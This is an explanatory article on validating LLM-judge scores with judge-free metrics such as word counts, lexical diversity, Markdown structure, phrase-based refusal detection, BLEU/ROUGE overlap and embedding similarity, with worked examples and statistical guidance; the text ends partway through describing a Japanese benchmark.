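# Cross-checking LLM judge scores with judge-free metrics of model behaviour

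## What an LLM judge's score and a judge-free metric each measure

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. The answers usually come from another language model, the judged model. Developers use judges' scores to compare versions of a product, rank models and select training data. A judge-free metric is a number computed from the same answers by a fixed rule, or by a model pinned to one version, without asking any language model for a verdict. Examples include average word count and the share of answers that contain a bulleted list. Cross-checking a score means computing both kinds of number on the same answers and seeing whether one explanation fits both.

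Suppose a team runs the same 200 prompts through the old and new versions of its assistant, an LLM judge grades every answer from 1 to 10, and the average rises from 7.4 to 7.8. The higher average alone doesn't show that the assistant improved. The new version may get more facts right, or it may give much the same answers with more headings and an extra paragraph. The company that hosts the judge may also have updated it between the two runs, or the rise could be due to chance.

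### How a judge produces a score

In single-answer grading, the judge model receives one question and one answer and returns a score. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and a variant that adds a reference solution to the prompt. The reference matters most when a wrong answer can mislead the judge. On ten mathematics questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference.

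In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments but can miss a small difference between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if someone replaces the judge. The team in the example used single-answer grading, so it carries that risk.

The judge's prompt usually contains a rubric, a written description of what to reward. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used a rubric for a score from 0 to 100 covering correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and writing constraints, with a description for each band of about twenty points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) split safety into six yes-or-no questions, including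 whether the answer is a refusal and whether it contains a warning.

A rubric is meant to define the construct, which is the quality that a score should measure, such as helpfulness or accuracy. This is easy to get wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces how papers defined "fluency" in SummEval, a benchmark of human-rated summaries. The original annotators saw five summaries side by side and rated on a five-point scale whether the sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later papers reported fluency scores from LLM judges on the benchmark, but one kept that definition, another wrote its own, and the third gave none. Their scales variously went up to 3, 5, 10 and 100.

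LLM judges became standard because they were faster and cheaper than human raters and worked, more or less, on open-ended questions. The older automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count words shared with a reference answer, which helps little when a question has many good answers. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes on six models' answers from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

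With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Without ties, where random choice would give 50%, agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unevenly matched ones. Two successive versions of one assistant are likely to be closely matched, so 70% is a better guide to the team's problem than 85%.

### What a judge-free metric measures

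Judge-free metrics fall into four families. Length and structure metrics count words, sentences, paragraphs and list items. Wording metrics describe vocabulary, for instance the ratio of distinct words to all words, or the rate of hedges such as "possibly". Overlap metrics measure how much of a text, in characters or words, reappears in a comparison text, such as a reference answer or the old version's answer to the same prompt. Embedding metrics use a model that turns texts into vectors, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and measure the distance between the vectors. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) lists many metrics from the first two families. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) treats string comparison, embeddings and LLM judges as separate kinds of metric, and distinguishes embeddings of content from embeddings trained to capture an author's style.

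The first two families give exact measurements of surface features, the properties of a text that a program can compute without understanding it. A word count needs no validation as a measure of words, and the same text always gives the same count. An embedding is just as repeatable as long as the embedding model doesn't change. These numbers can mislead when they are read as measures of quality. Changing "1987" to "1978" in a correct answer makes it wrong, but the length stays the same, almost all the wording is unchanged, and the embedding probably barely changes.

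### Four reasons a score moves

The first possible source of the rise from 7.4 to 7.8 is a change in the content of the answers, meaning what they assert and whether it is right and useful. The second is a change in their surface features. Either would be a behavioural change, because the distribution of the judged model's outputs on the same prompts would be different. A surface change such as clearer headings may well make an answer more helpful but can't make it more accurate, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on what the score is meant to measure.

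The judge is the third source. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can change while the answers stay the same. They treat the score as the output of a pipeline that includes the selection of test items, the judge model, its prompt and settings, and the code that extracts a verdict from its reply. In one of their experiments, two judges debated before a final verdict, and accuracy shifted by as much as 0.317. Yang and colleagues did not attribute the shift to the debate, because the extraction code had recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict and had not stored the raw replies.

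Sampling noise is the fourth. The judged model gives a different answer each time it runs, the judge may too, and 200 prompts are only a sample of what users ask. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 200 has a standard error of √(4/200 + 4/200) = 0.2. The observed rise is twice that. Two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. (Comparing the versions prompt by prompt usually narrows the error, because hard prompts are hard for both.)

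Word counts and overlap scores give direct evidence about the second source. They also give indirect evidence about the third, because changing the judge does not change them. They give almost no evidence about the first, which is why a judge is used.

### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and valid if those measurements reflect the construct it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take these terms from social science measurement theory and explain that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, applies the same idea of validity by requiring that scores be interpretable in terms of the concept they are supposed to assess.

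Tiwari provides a simple case of a judge being consistent without being accurate. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers, nine people rated each answer, and two open-weight judges graded each one three times. One of the judges, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human rating, and they were 23 points too high on average on the 100-point scale. The human raters agreed closely with one another (mean correlation 0.967), so vague human standards don't explain the gap. These are small, old judges grading a very weak model, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. However, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an audit of 21 judges, also found two that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured one answer position.

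Reliability is still worth checking first because it needs no human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines it as the share of variance in the scores that reflects true differences in quality. The paper uses the conventional minimum of 0.7 and compares a judge with humans only after the judge has met it. A judge that fails this check is useless for detecting small differences. Passing shows only that the judge measures something consistently, and that something may not be quality.

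### Agreement corrected for chance

Validity is usually tested by comparing the judge's labels with human ones, and the percentage of matches is a poor summary when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each kept their own proportion of yes and no but handed the labels out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative below it. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a set of hypothetical tables. One of them, read here as a judge and a human labelling 100 answers, looks like this:

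| | Human: acceptable | Human: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two raters match on 85 of 100 answers. One labels 90% of the answers "acceptable" and the other 85%, so by chance they would both label an answer "acceptable" at a rate of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both label it "unacceptable" at a rate of 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, for a total of 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. In another table, the raters also match on 85 of 100 answers, but the labels split almost evenly and kappa is 0.70.

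Kappa is low because a program that labelled every answer "acceptable" would also match this human 85 times out of 100, and its kappa would be 0. The judge in the table does somewhat better, but it rejected only 5 of the 15 answers the human rejected.

Kappa can also mislead. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared one judge's verdicts on the same answers in six languages, the verdicts on refusal matched 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.00. Almost none of those answers were refusals, so the data could hardly test whether the judge can spot them, and the zero doesn't show that it does so badly. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a different statistic for such lopsided tables. Printing the table's four cells next to any coefficient avoids most of the confusion.

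### Why a second judge is a weak check

People who doubt one judge often add another, or let several vote. If five judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is still right only 75% of the time, and the four extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

Yang and colleagues measured where real juries fall between those extremes. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky answer pairs, they sampled the same judge several times with some randomness and took the majority vote. When a Qwen3 judge was repeated this way, the correlation between its errors was 0.944 to 0.972. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

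The judge in that last result is wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. Instead, the extra votes barely changed it. The better evidence that correlation is the cause comes from the single-model juries on LLMBar. A formula that assumed independence predicted their accuracy with a median error of 0.078, and one that included the measured correlation had a median error of 0.008. Juries of repeated MiniMax judges had lower correlations, 0.664 to 0.706. Juries that mixed model families also fell short of the accuracy predicted under independence.

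A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts such correlations into a number of effective votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. Five Qwen3 votes with a correlation of 0.944 amount to about 1.05 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled the logical relation between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority label from 100 human annotators was taken as the right answer. The nine models amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would predict fewer than one. Some of those items are hard for people too, but Kohli found that shared difficulty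 explained only a small part of the shortfall.

More accurate judges still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At that correlation, adding a second judge raises the number of effective votes only from 1 to 1.28. The experiment does not identify the cause. Shared training data is an obvious candidate. Wrong reference labels are another, because every judge that answered those pairs correctly would be marked wrong. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open models than with each other. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier judges (these three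 and three Gemini models) raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 93.3% accurate.

When ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, the right significance test uses 100 observations, one per pair, rather than 1,000, one per vote. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system came out significantly better when each vote counted as an observation, but not when each pair did.

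Judges can also share an error because they all received the same bad question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models in which the judge flagged any statement that contradicted the facts, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake was marked as hallucinating. Three capable judges reproduced the failure when the study scored their labels the original way. Such reports were more common in one arm of the experiment, so the error biased the comparison, and averaging over more judges would not have removed the bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement among judges is no evidence of valid evaluation.

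### What independence means here

Two signals that both track quality should rise and fall together, but their errors can still be independent. Cross-checking requires this independence, meaning that among answers of the same true quality, an error in one signal should not make an error in the other more or less likely.

Judge-free metrics often fail, but mostly for different reasons than LLM judges do. A false paragraph that is confident and well phrased may fool three judges that learned from similar text, but it has no special effect on a word count. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, directly compares the two kinds of measure on 45 solutions that people had graded blind. Three word-overlap scores correlated at about 0.7 with the human grades. The more a solution overlapped with the reference, the lower the judge's score tended to be relative to the human grade (correlations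 of −0.43 to −0.54), so each measure carried information that the other lacked. The sample is small, and the graders worked from the same reference solution, which raises the correlation between any overlap measure and their grades.

A judge and a metric can err for different reasons and still err on the same answers. *SMILE* (2025), which proposes a metric for question answering, reviewed 225 human-evaluated responses and found that verbose or generic ones caused problems for both judges and embedding metrics. Judges can over-reward concrete-looking detail. An embedding metric can mark down a long correct answer because the reference is only a few words long, and pass a short wrong one because it is on topic. Embedding distance is therefore a poor check on a judge when answers are verbose, and a plain word count is a safer one to start with.

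## Counting length, wording and structure

Counts of words, phrases and formatting need only the text of the answers, so a team can compute them for every answer and recompute them later from saved files. Interpreting a change in a count is harder, partly because most counts change when answers get longer.

### Length

A word count depends on how the text is split, for example whether "well-known" counts as one word or two. A token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes, and two tokenizers often give different counts for the same answer. Sentence counters make mistakes on abbreviations and on list items with no full stop. These problems matter little if the team applies the same rule to both versions of its assistant.

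One very long answer can distort the mean. Suppose the new version gets stuck on one of 200 prompts and repeats itself for 4,000 words where the old version wrote 150. That answer raises the mean by about 19 words, while the median barely moves. But the median doesn't change if only the longest quarter of the answers get longer, so it helps to report the 90th percentile as well.

Length also tends to vary far more between prompts than between versions, because one user asks for a capital city and another for a cover letter. Subtracting the old answer's length from the new one's for each prompt removes most of that variation. If lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words in each version, the difference between the mean lengths of 200 answers from each has a standard error of √(150²/200 + 150²/200) = 15 words. If the two versions' lengths correlate at 0.9 across prompts, the mean of the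 paired differences has a standard error of 15 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 4.7 words. An increase of 12 words would be hard to distinguish from noise without pairing, but fairly clear with it. The median of the paired differences is also little affected by a single extremely long answer.

An answer may be longer because it covers more points, repeats itself or adds warnings, and a word count doesn't distinguish these. Readability formulas don't help much, because they combine simple ratios such as words per sentence and syllables per word. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) ranked such formulas, plain counts and model-based metrics by how closely they followed reading-level labels on five English datasets. The best traditional metric, a count of difficult words, had an average rank of 8.6, against 2.4 to 3.2 for three LLM judges. A plain word count's correlation with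 the labels ranged in strength from 0.06 on literary and informational excerpts to 0.46 on explanations by GPT-4. A change in a readability score is therefore best reported as a change in sentence and word length.

### Wording

The simplest vocabulary measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text grows, because words such as "the" keep recurring and new words become rarer. Distinct-n applies the same idea to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and researchers usually compute it on all of a system's answers pooled together:

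distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

It has the same problem with length. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, generated texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution of words, and the score fell sharply as the texts got longer. They proposed dividing instead by the number of distinct words one would expect if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

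adjusted distinct = D / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here D is the number of distinct words, C the total number of words and V the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 30,522, going from 30,000 to 60,000 words doubles the original denominator but raises the adjusted one only from about 19,100 to 26,200. For ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score correlated with human diversity ratings at 0.70 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for the original score. These gains are small and come from only ten systems, and on Twitter text the adjusted score still fell as length increased.

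The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) deals with length differently. It slides a window of n words along the text one word at a time and averages the ratio over all windows:

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ) / (n × k), with k = N − n + 1

N is the number of words in the text and Vᵢ is the number of distinct words in window i. *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) suggests a window of at most 100 words for detecting repetition, and a window of up to the length of the shortest text for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary.

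Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, points out that the average does not count repeats too far apart to fall in the same window, and that words near the start and end of a text count for less because they fall into fewer windows. In his example of a five-word text where one word occurs once and another four times, MATTR with a window of three ranges from 0.44 to 0.67 depending only on where the single word stands. For a whole text he prefers HD-D, the average type-token ratio of all possible samples of n words from the text.

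More varied wording is not necessarily better writing. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), texts by language models had a higher MATTR than texts by people (43.0 against 38.5 on the paper's scale), although they were also much longer. Selecting for variety may also favour shorter texts. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reproduced a method that uses entropy (how unpredictable the wording is to a model) to pick diverse stories as training examples. The stories it picked were on average 50 words shorter than those it rejected.

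Some repetition is visible only across answers, for instance when every reply opens with the same sentence. A quick way to detect it is the compression ratio, which is the size of a file containing all the answers divided by its size after gzip compression. Repetitive text compresses better, so a higher ratio means less variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends this measure, although its prose describes the inverse ratio while its equation and results use this one. In its comparison of news summaries, StableLM's averaged 133 words and had a ratio of 2.72, while GPT-4's averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. Cutting all summaries to the length of the shortest one for the same article removed most of the gap, with ratios of 2.39 and 2.29.

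The same paper recommends a self-repetition score, which measures how often 4-grams recur across answers. For each 4-gram in an answer, the metric counts the other answers that contain it. The answer's score is the natural logarithm of one plus the sum of these counts, and the overall score is the average across answers. If all 200 answers end with "I hope this helps" and share no other 4-grams, the score is ln(199 + 1), or about 5.3. If only 100 of them end that way, it is about 2.3.

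Teams also count hedges, apologies and first-person phrases such as "I think". They can report a rate per 100 words or the share of answers with at least one match. The share rises with length even when the rate doesn't, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a match. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) makes this point about recurring grammatical patterns and normalises for length. More hedging could mean that the model has become more honest about uncertainty or merely more evasive, and someone has to read the answers to find out which. Such counts may still help predict a judge's errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used counts of words, paragraphs and modal verbs, along with embeddings, to predict when an LLM judge would agree with human experts.

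Word lists can also produce a trend by accident. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, applied HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful and hurtful words, to answers about American and North Korean people. The tokenizer split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can", so every refusal counted as a match. On one set of prompts, answers about North Koreans had an average score 1.50 times that of answers about Americans. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.97.

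### Structure and checkable instructions

Structure metrics mostly count Markdown symbols, the plain-text notation many chat models use for formatting. A heading is a line that starts with one to six hash signs and a space. A list item starts with a dash, an asterisk or a number. Double asterisks enclose bold text, and three backticks open and close a code block. The program should remove code blocks before counting anything else, because Python comments also start with a hash sign and could be counted as headings.

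The share of answers with a feature is usually more informative than the average number per answer. A jump from 20% to 70% in the share of answers with headings often points to a new system prompt or a new style in the training data. These measures don't show whether the headings match the text below them, or whether a list of three items should have been one sentence.

A standard parser can test whether an output is valid JSON, a format that other programs read. Valid JSON with a friendly sentence in front of it fails this test, and whether that matters depends on the program that receives it. If the output parses but has the wrong contents, checking it against a schema, a formal list of required fields and their types, catches a missing field but not a wrong price.

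A program can check whether a response follows some written instructions in the same way. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has about 500 prompts with 25 types of these instructions, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. It reports the share of instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts on which it followed all of them. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently, will follow all three instructions in a prompt only 73% of the time. A looser score repeats the check with the first line, the last line and any asterisks removed, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is" doesn't cause a failure.

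Unlike most judge-free metrics, these checks directly measure the property they are meant to assess. If the instruction is to write 400 words, a 390-word answer has not followed it. But a word count doesn't assess content, so 400 words of nonsense would pass.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the old version of the assistant gives this plain answer:

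> Boil the egg for ten minutes. Then put the egg in cold water so the yolk stops cooking.

The new version gives an elaborated one:

```
You should probably boil the egg for about ten minutes.

- **Boil:** Keep the egg in boiling water for ten minutes.
- **Cool:** Put the egg in cold water so the yolk stops cooking.

I hope this helps!
```

For the table, words are lower-case strings without punctuation or Markdown marks, n-grams can cross sentence boundaries, and the list of hedges includes "probably" and "about".

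| Metric | Plain | Elaborated |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 18 | 36 |
| Sentences | 2 | 4 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Distinct words | 15 | 25 |
| Type-token ratio | 15/18 = 0.83 | 25/36 = 0.69 |
| MATTR, window of 10 | 81/90 = 0.90 | 259/270 = 0.96 |
| MATTR, window of 18 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 264/342 = 0.77 |
| HD-D, samples of 18 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Distinct-2 | 16/17 = 0.94 | 31/35 = 0.89 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 0 | 5.6 |
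| Uses of "I" per 100 words | 0 | 2.8 |
| Apologies | 0 | 0 |
| List items | 0 | 2 |
| Bold phrases | 0 | 2 |
| Headings, code blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Valid JSON | no | no |
| Follows "use at most 25 words" | yes | no |

The first MATTR figure comes from sliding a ten-word window along the plain answer. The window has nine positions, with 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9 and 9 distinct words, which add up to 81 out of a possible 90.

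The elaborated answer has a lower type-token ratio, which suggests a less varied vocabulary. HD-D, which compares equal numbers of words, is almost the same for both answers, so nearly all of the gap in type-token ratio is due to length. The elaborated answer scores higher on MATTR with a window of 10 words but lower with a window of 18, because several of its repeats, including "ten minutes", are exactly ten words apart, and a ten-word window never contains both copies. The adjustment by Liu and colleagues has no effect on texts this short, because the expected number of distinct words among 36 words is 35.98.

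The compression ratio and the self-repetition score are missing because they describe sets of answers. The compression ratio is close to meaningless for a single short text because gzip adds 18 bytes to every file, and the plain answer has only 87 characters.

No number in the table would change if both answers said two minutes instead of ten.

### Detecting refusals

Users will notice if a model declines more requests after an update. Counting refusals by phrase matching takes the least compute. *SLDR* (2026) defines a refusal as an answer that, once converted to lower case, contains at least one of six phrases. These include "cannot" and "sorry", but also "it is not" and "it's important to", so the rule counts "It is not hard to boil an egg" as a refusal.

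Specific phrases produce few false positives. Kashif and colleagues searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also flagged any answer under 50 characters. On one of their two sets of prompts, the rule flagged 67 of 360 answers, and a check by hand found that 63 of these were refusals. The four false positives had a matching phrase in the middle of the answer.

False alarms from keyword rules can also far outnumber the real refusals. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined 28,000 answers to harmless questions from models that mostly ran with added safety prompts. Their old keyword rule had flagged 7,532 answers, while an LLM judge's labels implied about 138 refusals. One of the safety prompts told the model to consider whether the request was "harmful, illegal, or unethical". The models repeated those words before answering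 normally, and the keyword list included "harmful" and "unethical". The judge's refusal labels were unstable when repeated, so 138 is a rough figure, but that instability is far too small to explain the gap. Since the false alarms depended on the safety prompt, they also distorted the comparison between prompts.

Missed refusals can bias a comparison just as badly. On their other set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues found that the original search pattern had missed 20 refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. All 20 were answers to prompts about North Koreans. Correcting the pattern raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76.

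Searching for set phrases can miss many refusals, because models often decline in other words. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared detectors with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. A widely used list of 31 phrases caught 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged four other answers, which gives a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of the 47% found by human labelling. A trained classifier caught 87 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 other answers. Its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 77.5% for the list.

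The gap was narrower in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which used XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. On the 401 answers where three annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time and the WildGuard classifier did 96.3% of the time. The annotators disagreed on the other 49 answers. In the paper's examples of these, the model asked for clarification, or said it couldn't help and then partly did.

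Phrase matching works best on models that refuse in stock phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models (those without instruction training) don't reliably produce such phrases.

LLM judges handle indirect wording better. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge sorted 200 answers into helping, deflecting and refusing outright. Its kappa with two human reviewers was 0.891 and 0.933, compared with 0.883 between the reviewers. A judge still needs a definition of refusal. The judge in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) labelled answers as engaging with a harmful request when the model had withheld the harmful content and pointed the user to support services, which made the refusal rates of Anthropic's models look low. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used written rules for such cases, counting a soft deflection with no substance as a refusal and a request for missing information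 as ambiguous.

A judge or a trained classifier is therefore better for estimating how often a model refuses. Many of these classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so their errors may not be independent of an LLM judge's. The classifier also has to be trained to detect refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* explains that a safety classifier will correctly label a refusal of a harmless question as safe, and so fail to flag it.

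Phrase matching is good enough for detecting a change only if its error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose both versions refuse 10% of prompts, but the phrase list catches 90% of the old version's refusals and only 56% of the new one's, which are worded more gently. The measured rate falls from 9% to 5.6% even though the true rate hasn't changed. Reading a sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each version guards against this. The unflagged sample has to be fairly large, because even if 50 unflagged answers contain no refusals, the true share of refusals among unflagged answers could still be as high as about 6%.

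Refusals should also stay in the dataset, though evaluators of bias often drop them before scoring. In Kashif and colleagues' first dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and dropping the refusals hid that difference. Including them did not reveal it either, because the seven scoring tools, including four LLM judges, scored one answer at a time, and a difference in refusal rates can only be measured across many answers. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the content scores, with a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then help.

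### Choices to make before the run

Both versions should receive the same prompts, including the system prompt, and use the same sampling settings. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, affects vocabulary on its own. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), MATTR at temperature 1 was at least as high as at temperature 0 for every model in English and all but one in Czech. The output limit also matters, because a cap of 300 tokens would hide a change from 400 tokens to 600. The team should also record the tokenizer version and keep the word-splitting rules and phrase lists in a file that doesn't change between runs.

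Evaluators should choose the metrics, and settings such as the MATTR window, before looking at any results. In the egg example, someone who picked the window afterwards could report that vocabulary had become either richer or poorer. One main metric for each concern is usually enough, since many of them measure nearly the same thing.

The last choice is how to correct for running many tests. If a team tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose five metrics give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.30. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/5, or 0.01, and keeps only the first metric. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure, and keeps two. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarm to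 at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/5 and keeps the metrics with the k smallest p-values, which here is four metrics. Holm's method suits a decision about whether to release the new version, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of changes to investigate.

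## Comparing outputs by overlap, embeddings and distribution

Overlap and embedding metrics compare each answer with another text, and two-sample tests compare all of one version's answers with all of the other's.

### Word overlap with a reference

BLEU, a metric from 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of an answer's n-grams also occur in the reference. For each n from 1 to 4, a program divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the answer, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. An n-gram can't match more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. The score combines the precisions:

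BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. Without this penalty, an answer of a few words likely to be in the reference would score well. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, mostly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the answer contains. ROUGE-1 uses single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

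Suppose the reference is "Boil the egg for ten minutes."

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the egg for two minutes. | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Cook it in boiling water for ten minutes. | 3/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the right one on both metrics. BLEU often gives single sentences a score of zero, because one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. On a large test set, BLEU adds up the matches from all sentences before dividing, so zeros are rare. Using several references per question also helps, because a good paraphrase is more likely to match one of them.

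### Embeddings

Embedding metrics are meant to recognise paraphrases. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors a and b of two texts:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore compares single tokens instead of whole texts. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on its context, so "cook" and "boil" can have similar vectors. BERTScore matches each token of the answer with the most similar token of the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It computes recall the same way, starting from the reference's tokens, and then combines the two.

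*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic metrics, warns that two sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings if they differ only by a negation. A rough calculation shows why. Many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. If each vector has length 1, replacing one token out of 40 moves the average by at most 2/40 = 0.05, ignoring small shifts in the other 39 vectors. If the average has a length of 0.7, its direction turns by about 4 degrees at most, and the cosine similarity between the two texts stays above 0.997. Changing "ten" to "two" probably moves the average much less, because number words have similar vectors. A program that extracts the numbers from both texts and compares them is a better check for wrong numbers.

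Cosine similarity also depends heavily on the embedding model. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) rewrote two comments on students' mathematical reasoning in a more formal style without changing their content. The similarity score rose by 17% with the embedding model Sentence-BERT and by 82% with MiniLM-L12, while the scores from two LLM judges changed by 5% or less. The test used only two comments, but it shows how a new house style could look like a change in meaning.

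A team has to use the same version of the embedding model throughout, preferably by downloading its weights, since a provider can update a hosted model. Vectors from different models can't be compared, because each model has its own coordinate system. The input limit also matters, because a model that reads only the first 512 tokens will miss any change near the end of a long answer. Keeping the answers as well as the vectors lets the team embed everything again if it has to switch models.

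When the comparison text is the old version's answer, the team also needs a baseline, which is the average similarity between two runs of the old version. Suppose the old and new answers have an average similarity of 0.88. If the baseline is also 0.88, the difference between the answers is probably due to sampling. If the baseline is 0.96, the new version has changed something.

### How well these scores track quality

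Overlap works best when good answers to a question look alike. Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) built a Japanese benchmark with this property in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*. They wrote 50 questions based on the national curriculum, such as "What is renewable energy?", and a sample answer of about 100 characters for each. Three large open-weight models then each wrote a million answers to every question. Handwritten rules removed known errors, and a filter removed any answer with a 5-gram that occurred only once among all the answers to its question. The reference set has 1,000 answers per question, almost all close to 100 characters long.

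The benchmark score is the average of three parts:

- Fluency adds up how often the answer's runs of one to ten characters occur in the reference set.
- Truthfulness is roughly the share of its three-character runs that have a frequency of at least 0.5% in the reference set.
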